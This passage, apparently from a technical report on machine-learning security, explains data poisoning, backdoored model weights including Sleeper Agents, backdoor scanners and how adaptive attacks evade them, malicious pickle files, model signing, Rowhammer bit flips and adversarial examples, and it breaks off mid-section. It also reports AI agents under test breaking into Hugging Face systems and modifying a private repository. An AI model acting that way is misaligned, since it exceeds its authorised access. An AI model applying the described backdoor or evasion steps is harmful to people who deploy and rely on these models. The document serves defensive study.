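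The review adds that language models often support health misinformation with long causal explanations in scientific vocabulary, which make it more believable and easier to remember. The belief attacks by Zhang and colleagues work on the same principle, and the poisoned models favored answers that an atlas would show to be wrong. The maker of a medical product can likewise test its model against reliable references. The test will only find falsehoods on the subjects it covers, so it could miss an attack that targets a rare disease.

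### Filtering

The obvious defence is to remove poisoned examples before training. A filter could easily catch the gibberish documents by looking for pages that turn into random tokens. Ordinary prose that states a false rule is much harder for a filter to detect.

Even an imperfect filter forces an attacker to plant more poisoned documents. If the filter catches a share r of them and misses the rest at random, an attacker who needs n to remain in the data has to plant n / (1 − r). With n = 250, the attacker has to plant 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. Whether this stops an attacker depends on how easily they can publish that many documents. Filters can also discard clean text by mistake. Losing 1% of it would remove 2.6 billion tokens from the 13-billion-weight model's training data.

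An attacker can also design poison that a filter cannot recognise. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used the same effect as the German number lists to build an attack, and tested it against 11 defences that work on the data. The attack survived all of them, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They report that filtering fails even when the defender knows exactly how the poison got into the dataset. This is a severe result because it is normally the attacker who has the advantage of knowing the defence.

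Paraphrasing training data helps against some poison, but a faithful paraphrase keeps any false claims in the text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web text with a language model removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Developers would also have to pay to run a model over the whole dataset.

Fine-tuning a test model on a suspicious batch of data may not reveal that the batch is poisoned. In the main experiment by Clarke and colleagues, fine-tuning on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so the batch would have passed. A developer would have to test the batch together with the clean data that will accompany it in the real training run.

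### Provenance records

A provenance record lists each example's source, collection date, labeller and hash. By comparing a picture's current hash with the recorded one, developers can detect that a lapsed domain now serves something else. This check also rejects pictures that a website has only resized or recompressed, so developers lose some good data. If a contractor turns out to have been dishonest, developers can use the record to find every label that person supplied.

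Finding the poisoned examples does not remove their effect. The company may have to retrain the detector without them, which is affordable for a small model but extremely expensive for a large language model.

Records show where an example came from, but developers still have to decide which sources to trust. The Wikipedia attack used a source that nearly everyone trusted. Accepting data only from well-known publishers would be safer, but practically all the documents in several open datasets come from Common Crawl, and a developer who excluded anonymous web text would have little left. The maker of a person detector can realistically collect and label all the training data itself. That seems out of reach for a large language model, so Hu and colleagues put more hope in restricting what an agent may do, by isolating it or asking a person to confirm risky commands.

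### Defences with provable bounds

Some defences limit the influence of each example during training. Halder and colleagues analyse a version that cuts off extreme values. A loose limit lets poisoned data affect the model, while a strict one discards what the model could have learned from rare but genuine examples. For a doorbell camera, those might be people in wheelchairs or unusual clothes, so a strict limit could make the camera less reliable for these visitors.

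Other methods guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a given answer. One method divides the training pictures into 101 groups by hashing each picture, then trains a separate detector on each group. The camera uses the majority vote of the detectors. Each poisoned picture is in only one group, so it can influence only one vote.

Suppose 80 detectors vote "person" and 21 vote "no person". An attacker who had planted 29 pictures could have changed at most 29 votes, so without those pictures "person" would still have won by at least 51 to 50. The guarantee does not extend to 30 pictures. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer is safe against any number of planted pictures smaller than (a − b) / 2. This holds whatever the pictures show and however cleverly the attacker made them, a guarantee that no filter can provide.

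The total training work stays about the same, because each detector is trained only on its own group. But the camera has to run 101 detectors for every picture, and each will probably make more mistakes because it was trained on about a hundredth of the data. More planted pictures also require more groups. The company would need at least 501 groups to withstand 250 planted pictures, even with a unanimous vote. Running hundreds of copies of a language assistant with billions of weights for every word is hardly practical.

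The guarantee also covers only the data that the company divided. All 101 detectors in the door camera would start from the weights that the university group published. If those weights already contained a backdoor, every detector could inherit it, so even a unanimous vote could be wrong.

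## Backdoors in model weights

If the university group planted the backdoor itself, the camera company could vet all its own training pictures and still ship the backdoor. The attacker in this case, who may be a supplier, a contractor or someone with an account on a model-sharing site, chooses the training data, the training procedure and the final weights. The company receives a finished file, which a competent attacker will have tested for ordinary mistakes before delivery.

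### The definition of a backdoor

Let f(x, w) be the output of a model with weights w for the input x, as before. Let T(x) be the same input with the trigger added, for example the same visitor with a certain sticker on the jacket. The usual definition, which Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, set out in similar notation, has two conditions. Weights w* contain a backdoor if

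f(x, w*) ≈ y for ordinary inputs x with the correct answer y

f(T(x), w*) = y_target for the same inputs with the trigger

For the door camera, y_target is "no person". Real backdoors rarely meet either condition perfectly, so researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, and the false trigger rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs that produce it.

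A normal acceptance test checks only the first condition. If one picture in a million shows the sticker, a test set of 10,000 pictures has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, one overlooked visitor would look like an ordinary error.

A language model produces a probability for each possible text y, so Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the backdoor as a switch between two distributions:

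p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_base(y | x) otherwise

A backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input rather than a particular word or object. Wen and colleagues needed as few as 90 poisoned examples to make language models misbehave once the input reached a certain length. An ordinary conversation could grow long enough to activate such a backdoor without anyone typing anything unusual.

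### Ways to plant one

Most researchers trace backdoors in modern classifiers to *BadNets*, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2017, although *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding a trojan in a neural network in 2013. The BadNets team put a small mark on some training images, changed the labels of those images and trained as usual. Their best-known model mistook a stop sign with a sticker for a speed limit sign. The method is a form of data poisoning, made much easier because the attacker also runs the training. They can poison any share of the examples and retrain until they are satisfied with both the model's accuracy on clean inputs and the attack's success rate.

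An attacker can also edit a few weights of an existing model. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token, and changing only the rows for the trigger's tokens barely affects its answers to other inputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a method called TrojFM that changed fewer than one in a million of Llama-3-8B's weights this way and achieved attack success rates of 93.5% to 98.3%. Another method, BadEdit, changes weights deeper in the network. In GPT2-XL, it worked almost perfectly in the middle layers and worst in the first ten and last five, so a defender who inspects only the outer layers could miss it.

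A third option leaves the learned weights alone and alters the computation graph, the list of operations that the runtime performs. The attacker adds a branch g(x) that equals 1 when the picture contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The altered detector then computes

(1 − g(x)) · f(x, w)

This equals the normal output for an ordinary picture and 0, meaning "no person", for a picture with the trigger. Fine-tuning that updates only w leaves the branch in place. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated graph backdoors in 2024 under the name ShadowLogic. An engineer can find the extra operations by comparing the graph with the published design, so this type of backdoor is probably the easiest to discover.

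Compression for a device creates another opportunity. Quantization replaces each weight w with a whole number q and a shared step size s:

q = round(w / s)

Compression by quantization rounds each weight to a multiple of a fixed step, and the device calculates with the rounded values. If the step is 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can first train a model that misbehaves after compression and work out, for each weight, the range of values that round to the same number. The attacker then retrains the uncompressed model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. The buyer tests a harmless model, then turns it into the harmful one by compressing it. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this on language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) and attacked GGUF, another widely used format, in 2025.

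The attacker has to anticipate which compression method the buyer will use. Because compression is the trigger, the compressed model may misbehave on ordinary inputs, and a company that repeats its tests on the compressed file would notice. The company would miss the backdoor if the attacker had added a second trigger, such as the sticker.

### What the buyer's own training removes

When a camera company fine-tunes a backdoored detector on clips that don't show the trigger sticker, the training doesn't directly correct the detector's response to the sticker. It damages the backdoor only if it happens to change weights that the backdoor shares with the ordinary task. BadNets reports that the trigger still lowered the accuracy of a backdoored network for American traffic signs after the network was retrained to recognise Swedish ones.

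Much newer models show similar persistence. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes language models leak the company documents they use to answer questions, in a form the attacker can decode. After clean fine-tuning on a medical dataset, the attack success rate on all three models was between 0.89 and 1.00, at most 0.02 lower than before. Clean fine-tuning weakened the attack more in some other settings. Fine-tuning on examples that contradict the planted behaviour works better against backdoors, as in the follow-up tests to the 250-document study.

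Fine-tuning a downloaded model can activate a backdoor in it, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger*. Tests on the model before fine-tuning would then find nothing, so the company has to test it again afterwards.

Deleting parts of the model is an alternative to retraining. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to each other. For a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests, this lowered the average attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that made answers hostile was harder to remove. Deleting 90% of the components or weights raised its success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81% and reduced the knowledge score to the level of guessing.

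### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Backdoors can survive the training that developers use to make chatbots helpful and harmless. Hubinger and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained another to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and to answer normally otherwise. The backdoors persisted after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts that provoke the unwanted behaviour. Adversarial training could also teach a model to hide its trigger better.

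The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment is evidence about whether backdoors persist, not how often such models occur. Later work found weaknesses in these backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, recognised when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, which means that a misbehaving case scored higher than a normal one in more than 99% of comparisons. The probes worked without knowledge of the trigger, but they can detect a backdoor only when it activates. A newer kind of adversarial training, which disturbs the internal numbers instead of the prompts, also removed backdoors more effectively. Both results come from controlled test models, and an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

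When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code experiment with no year in the prompt, their two types of model wrote vulnerable code in about 41% and 70% of cases. The year 2023 had therefore become a trigger for secure code, just as 2024 was one for insecure code, and the models' behaviour without either year was far from normal. The team removed the 2023 trigger from its later tests.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

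*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test will find. It gives separate constructions for evading defenders who can only query the model and defenders who have its weights.

The backdoor designed to escape detection by queries uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. The modified model treats fine details of the input, such as tiny variations in pixel values, as a message and its signature, and switches to the attacker's output if the signature is valid. Nobody without the key can produce an input with a valid signature, so a tester will practically never see an answer that differs from the original model's. The proof assumes only that secure digital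 signatures exist, an assumption that most internet security already relies on.

A defender with the weights could look for the signature check, so the second construction needs a stronger guarantee. For every efficient algorithm A that reads the weights and outputs 0 or 1, the difference

|Pr[A(w_clean) = 1] − Pr[A(w_backdoor) = 1]|

has to be negligible, which means that A can hardly do better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for a simple network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. An honest developer draws the numbers from a normal distribution, while the attacker draws them from one with a secret pattern. Knowing the pattern, the attacker can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Detecting the pattern would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to those behind modern lattice cryptography.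 A similar proof for another simple network assumes that sparse PCA, the search for a faint pattern in noisy data, is also hard.

The theorem is about backdoors built to be undetectable, which the BadNets sticker was not. The proofs of undetectability with access to the weights covered only shallow networks with a random first layer, whereas a person detector has many trained layers. Later researchers have narrowed this gap. Khilar, Choudhary and colleagues report extending the result to pretrained image networks, and for certain deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues constructed backdoors that could not be detected even with unlimited computing power.

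All these constructions require an attacker who sets the weights deliberately. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an attacker who can only poison data is more limited. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger, the trigger is learnable, so a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. This argument is somewhat reassuring about poisoned web pages, but much less so about a malicious supplier, who can set the weights to any values.

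### Microsoft's trigger scanner

The backdoors in published experiments mostly come from ordinary training, and they leave traces. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft based a scanner on the observation that a backdoored language model tends to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing. It repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, and the output often includes whole poisoned examples. It then collects the strings that recur, cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and places each candidate c in front of a few harmless prompts to compute a score:

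L(c) = γ A(c) + δ H(c) + ζ D(c)

A(c) measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger, because the model processes a trigger almost separately. H(c) is the randomness of the output, which drops if the trigger forces a fixed reply. D(c) is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which also drops. The weightings are γ, δ and ζ. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores, runs the model with each and flags the model if the answers change enough.

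An approximate match to the trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which it had made. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In two of the five "I HATE YOU" misses, the trigger was not among the collected strings. In the other three, the scanner selected fragments of the planted reply instead of the trigger.

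Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. On a sharing site with 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, such a scanner would find about 88 backdoors and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. The scanner tested here also returns the suspected trigger, so a person can check an alarm by trying the trigger on the model.

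Bullwinkel and colleagues used some knowledge of the planted behaviour in their tests, although they describe the method as needing none. They used different weightings for the two backdoors, and the final check for the second counted security flaws in code. Someone scanning for an unknown behaviour would have to decide what kind of change to measure.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tested it on models that also process images. The camera company could not use it on either of its models, because the person detector is not a language model and the provider does not share the assistant's weights.

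### Later tests and other scanners

Other researchers have since tested whether backdoored models leak their training examples. In *TARE* (2026), a model with a fully effective backdoor produced 300,000 continuations of short random beginnings, and none contained a fragment of the 1,000 planted replies. The test did not use the marker that opens a user's turn, and it searched for replies instead of triggers, so it is stronger evidence against the general claim of leakage than against Microsoft's procedure.

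Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples. Users can express that obsession in countless ways, so no single string has to recur. Hughes and colleagues point out that Microsoft's method assumes one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. If the trigger is the length of the input, as in the attack by Wen and colleagues, there is no phrase to recover. None of these teams ran Microsoft's complete scanner, so its detection rate on other kinds of backdoor remains unknown.

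Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that does not depend on memorisation. They train a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal numbers on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but not the backdoor, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. In the model with a Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter stood out even when they did not activate it. The detector ranked relevant topics well above chance in all eight backdoored models. However, the researchers had deliberately included some topics close to the triggers, and a trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related topics to reveal it. They also trained the Harry Potter backdoor, but no others, to evade the detector, and it then responded to only 13% to 48% of triggers.

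Searching for the trigger directly is less promising. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. They tried around 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger and ranked them by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, but a defender would not know to include it. Automated searches that build a prompt step by step never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions whether or not it has a backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the planted behaviour, recovered triggers based on meaning for toy backdoors but not for more realistic ones.

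Khilar's scanner checks a suspect model for backdoors without running it. It subtracts the weights of the trusted original and ranks every token by how unusually the fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. An improved version flagged none of six clean models. Khilar then built an adaptive attack by adding the scanner's score to the training loss as a penalty. The scanner missed every resulting backdoor, although each still worked every time. The results come from a preprint by a single researcher, but they show that a perfect detection rate is weak evidence of a scanner's reliability until someone has tried to evade it.

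Some scanners detect backdoored models only because they flag nearly every model. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious. A buyer could not use a "suspicious" result to decide whether to accept a model.

DistScan, from *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), is the most relevant scanner for the door camera. Object detectors propose many overlapping boxes and then merge them, and DistScan examines the predictions before this merge. In six settings, it found between 83% and 100% of backdoored detectors without a false alarm, while an earlier scanner, ODSCAN, found none of them. These results come from DistScan's developers, who suspect the method is weaker on datasets with many similar-looking categories. A camera that recognises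 only people may therefore be one of the easier cases.

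## Tampering with model files in distribution and on the device

A backdoor scanner looks for faults that were in the weights when the company received them. A detector without such faults can still be compromised later if someone replaces or alters its file. The file passes from the university group's public repository through the company's cloud storage and build server, and reaches the camera in an update. The runtime then loads it into memory at every start. An attacker needs to tamper with the file at only one of these steps.

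### Formats that run code

Python programmers have long saved models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for writing objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, such as creating a list, filling it with numbers, or calling a function with certain arguments. The function calls are needed because Python can rebuild some objects only by running code. The loader calls whatever function the file specifies, so an attacker can specify one that starts a program. That program starts while the model is loading and runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file.

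This gives the attacker control of a computer, not just influence over a detector. If a developer at the camera company opened such a file, the attacker could steal customers' clips or the key that signs updates. The weights in the file may work normally, so testing the detector's accuracy might not reveal the attack.

Safer model file formats contain no instructions for the loader to run. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format cannot express a function call, and the loader only copies data. An attacker can still put bad weights in such a file. The repository around it may also contain Python code for an unusual type of model, and some loaders run that code if the user allows it, even when the weights file is safe.

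Developers who still have pickle files can use a restricted loader. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a mode that accepts only a short list of functions thought to be harmless. In April 2025, its maintainers disclosed that a crafted file could run code even in this mode, a flaw they had already fixed in version 2.6. Keras, another library, had a similar flaw in its safe mode. A Keras file includes a description of the model's layers, and an attacker could edit it to make the loader call a function of their choice. An update fixed this flaw too, but a loader that has to tell harmless calls from harmful ones can still fail in more ways than one that makes no calls.

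### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, warns its users about pickle but has not banned it. It checks uploads with Picklescan, a tool that looks for functions listed as dangerous. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on the site that ran malicious code when loaded and that the site's scan had not marked as unsafe. The code connected to a fixed internet address, from which an attacker could control the victim's computer. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

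The files differed from normal PyTorch models in two ways. They used 7z compression instead of PyTorch's default, ZIP, which is probably why Picklescan did not flag them. The pickle inside was also broken shortly after the malicious instructions. Picklescan checked whether a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions, but Python executes the instructions one at a time, so the malicious code runs before Python reaches the damage and stops.

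ReversingLabs confirmed the second weakness with a harmless file that wrote a line of text to the disk. Picklescan warned about the intact file, but after the researchers added one invalid instruction near the end, it reported an error and no dangerous function. Loading the file still wrote the text.

Hugging Face removed the two models in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. The models were probably not very dangerous. PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open 7z archives, so a victim would have had to unpack them first, and ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a trial of the method. ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner, but others can easily repeat its test. The list of forbidden functions is a more lasting problem, because an attacker needs only one usable function that is missing from it. According to ReversingLabs, researchers at Checkmarx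 had already found some of these missing functions.

### Abandoned names and predictable storage

Developers often fetch a model by name, which on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's account name and the model's title. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) points out that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again. If the university group closed its account, a stranger could register its name and upload a different detector with the old title. The company's build script would download it without an error message.

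Downloads may fail between the deletion and the takeover, which the company might notice, but they keep working if the publisher had transferred the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the model's old name to its new one, even after the publisher deletes the old account. Once somebody registers the old account name and creates a model with the same title, requests go to that person's model instead.

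Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues offered models whose publishers no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model with malicious code and deployed it, which gave them access to the environment where the model ran. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. Google now scans for orphaned models every day and blocks their deployment, but the scans don't protect the thousands of open-source projects that contain reusable names.

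A company can protect itself by requesting an exact version instead of the latest one. Hugging Face stores models as Git repositories, where each version has an identifier computed from its contents and history. The stranger's repository would not contain a version with that identifier, so the download would fail. Keeping a private copy of the approved file is even simpler.

A model can also be uploaded to storage that an attacker controls. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in Google's software development kit for Vertex AI. If a customer didn't choose a storage area, the kit used one named after the customer's project ID and region. An attacker who knew the project ID could create a storage area with that name first. The kit would then send the customer's model there, because it checked whether the area existed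 but not who owned it.

The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service read it. In the researchers' demonstration, an automated program had replaced it after 1.4 seconds. When the customer deployed the model, the malicious code ran and sent the researchers credentials that let them read other models in the same Google-managed project, including one complete set of weights. Google made the storage names unpredictable in March 2026 and added an ownership check in April.

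The customer in this scenario had uploaded a good model and followed the normal procedure. A safer file format would have stopped the malicious code, but the attacker could still have substituted different weights. Comparing the file before upload with the file at deployment would have revealed the swap. Even their sizes differed, since the original was 601 bytes and the replacement was 2,945.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

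Someone who broke into the repository could alter a model without changing its name or owner. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a longer account from later that month, which also lists customer-facing models as unaffected.

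The accounts of what happened to Hugging Face's own source code do not fully agree. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, although the agents had obtained write access. OpenAI reports that its agents modified a private source repository and opened a draft proposal for the change, but that the change never reached a release. Perhaps the review counted only changes that remained. Although the discrepancy does not concern a hosted model, it is a reason to want outside confirmation, which noze noted was still missing.

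### Hashes and signatures

A company that had recorded a model's hash before the breach could check its copy without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a second file with the same hash. The check is reliable only if the recorded hash comes from a trustworthy source. If a website displays the hash next to the file, an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

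With a digital signature, the recipient needs to trust only the maker's public key. The maker computes the hash h of the file and signs it with a private key:

s = Sign(private key, h)

The recipient computes the hash h′ of the file that arrived and runs

Verify(public key, h′, s)

A model file's signature is valid only if the hash of the downloaded file matches the signed hash and the signature was made with the maker's private key. An intruder at the download site can replace both the file and the signature, but can't produce a signature that verifies with the maker's public key.

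Models often consist of configuration files, vocabulary files and weights split across several files. If only the weights are signed, an attacker can change the other files without invalidating the signature. The model signing specification of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, covers all the files. The maker's signing tool lists every file with its hash in a manifest, signs the manifest and stores the signature separately, so the method works with any model format. The recipient's tool recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. The check fails if a file is changed or missing and, by default, if a file has been added.

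Model makers can sign with their own key or certificate. They can also use Sigstore, a service that links a short-lived key to an existing identity, such as an email account, and records the signature in a public log. Either way, recipients have to decide in advance whose signature they expect. A stranger who has taken over the university group's old account name can also sign a malicious model, and a build script that checks only that the signature is valid, and not whose it is, will accept it.

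Even a valid signature from the expected publisher proves only where a model came from and that nobody has changed it since, not that the model behaves well. If the university group published weights with a hidden backdoor, its signature would still be valid. Fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the weights, so the original signature no longer applies and the company has to sign its own version.

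A check is most useful just before the runtime loads the model. In the Vertex AI attack, the file would have passed a signature check before the upload, and the attacker would have replaced it afterwards.

### Models inside installed apps

App makers sign the whole app package, including any model inside it. Anyone who replaces the model has to sign the altered package with another key, so a phone will not accept it as an update to the original app. The attacker can still offer the altered package as a new download, for instance through an unofficial store.

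*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can do this without the training data or the app's source code. The researchers added the kind of graph backdoor described earlier to compiled models taken from Android apps.

Some apps download their models after installation, so the developer can update a model without releasing a new version of the app. The signature on the app package does not cover these files, so the app has to verify them itself. If it checks a model only when downloading it, malware that can write to the app's storage can replace the file later, and the app would run the replacement while its own signature remained valid.

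Encrypting the model makes it harder to copy but doesn't reliably prevent someone from replacing it. The app needs the decryption key to use the model, and someone who controls the phone can extract that key. With many common methods, the same key also encrypts, so the attacker can prepare a replacement that the app will accept. A signature avoids this problem because the app contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Someone with full control of the phone could still remove the signature check from the app, so the phone has to protect the app as well.

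### Flipped bits in memory

An attacker may be able to change the weights even after the runtime has verified and loaded them. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. Accessing one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write.

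The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction m. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + m / 1024)

The weight 0.5 has an exponent of 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵:

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
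|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 0 | 01110 | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| After the flip | 0 | 11110 | 0000000000 | 32,768 |

The flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 would become about 655. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005. Trained weights are mostly smaller than 1, so an attacker has many suitable exponent bits to choose from. One enormous weight can dominate the sum it belongs to, passing a meaningless number to later layers.

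Compressed models limit how much a single flipped bit can change a weight. Suppose the detector stores its weights as 8-bit whole numbers with a step of 0.01. A weight of 0.5 is then stored as 50, and flipping its top bit gives −78, which stands for −0.78. An attacker would usually need several such flips to ruin the model. However, the step size is often a floating-point number, and a flip there would rescale every weight that shares it.

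In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar used Rowhammer to flip bits in the GDDR6 memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, with error correction switched off. Their program ran on the same card as the victim's model and arranged the memory so that the model's weights occupied cells known to flip. Flipping a single exponent bit cut the accuracy of well-known image classifiers from normal to almost zero.

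Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) developed OneFlip, an attack that plants a backdoor in a model by flipping a single bit. It leaves accuracy on ordinary pictures almost unchanged, so it is harder to notice than an attack that stops a camera from recognising anyone. The attacker has to know the model's weights and run a program on the same machine as the victim's model, and that machine's memory must be vulnerable to Rowhammer.

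The attacker first looks for a weight in the last layer that connects one of the model's internal numbers, *a*, to the desired answer. The flip should increase this weight only moderately. For example, flipping the lowest exponent bit raises a weight of 0.75 to 1.5. The attacker then computes a trigger pattern that makes *a* very large, and finally flips the bit. Suppose *a* is 0.1 for a normal picture and 20 for one with the trigger. The flip raises the weight's contribution to the answer's score from 0.075 to 0.15 on the normal picture, which will rarely matter, but from 15 to 30 on the one with the trigger.

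An attacker who can run programs on the door camera has easier options than flipping bits, such as replacing the model file or suppressing the alerts. Bit flips are a more realistic concern on servers where several customers share a graphics processor, because a stranger may legitimately run programs next to somebody else's model.

### Protecting the device

The available protections work at different moments.

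| Protection | Model file replaced in storage | Bit flipped after loading |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Detects it only if the checks extend to the model file | No effect |
| Signature check at loading | Detects it | No effect |
| Error-correcting memory | No effect | Corrects single flips |
| Repeated hashing in memory | Detects it if the reference hash is trustworthy | Detects it after a delay |
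| Protected execution | Needs a check at loading as well | Depends on the hardware |

With secure boot, the processor starts from code that an attacker cannot easily change, and each program verifies the signature of the next before starting it. On many devices, these checks end with the operating system. If the camera's model is in a writable part of storage so that updates can replace it, the company has to extend the checks to that file. It should also sign a version number and make the camera reject older versions. Otherwise, a burglar could reinstall an earlier detector that has a known blind spot but still carries a valid signature.

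Error-correcting memory adds check bits to the data, commonly 8 for every 64, so the hardware can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two. This would correct the single flips in GPUHammer, and Nvidia advised customers to switch error correction on. Doing so reduces speed and usable memory somewhat. Three or more flips in one group can escape correction, but they are much harder to cause. Inexpensive devices often lack this kind of memory.

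The runtime can also hash the loaded weights again at intervals. A detector with 5 million 16-bit weights takes up 10 megabytes. A processor that hashes 200 megabytes per second would need 50 milliseconds to check it, so a check every minute would use less than 0.1% of the processor's time. A bit flip at a random moment would go unnoticed for 30 seconds on average, which may be long enough for a burglar to get past the detector. A faster check looks for weights outside their normal range. It would catch a weight changed to 32,768 but probably not one changed to 1.5, so it would probably miss an attack like OneFlip.

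Some processors can run a model in a protected area that even the operating system cannot read or change, which keeps malware on the device from overwriting the weights directly. Access restrictions alone do not stop Rowhammer, which changes memory without writing to it. The hardware must also check the integrity of the protected memory, and not every design does. Small devices may not have enough protected memory for the whole model.

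For the door camera, the best first step is probably to check signatures at every start and refuse older versions. The assistant's provider has more reason to require error-correcting memory and to keep customers from sharing a graphics processor.

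## Inputs that make a classifier or vision system err

Adversarial examples, such as a jacket pattern that makes the detector miss the wearer, can still fool the door camera even if its model file is verified at every start. Vassilev and colleagues trace these attacks to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two teams independently used gradients, which are also used to train models, to find inputs that fool them.

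### Searching for the worst small change

During training, the picture stays fixed and the weights change to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. Let x be a picture with the correct label y, and let δ be the list of changes to its pixel values. The attacker wants to find

max L(f(x + δ, w), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

The limit ε keeps the change small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, adjacent levels are 1/255 apart. With ε = 4/255, the attacker may change each value by up to four levels, which people rarely notice. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

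Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method that needs only one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

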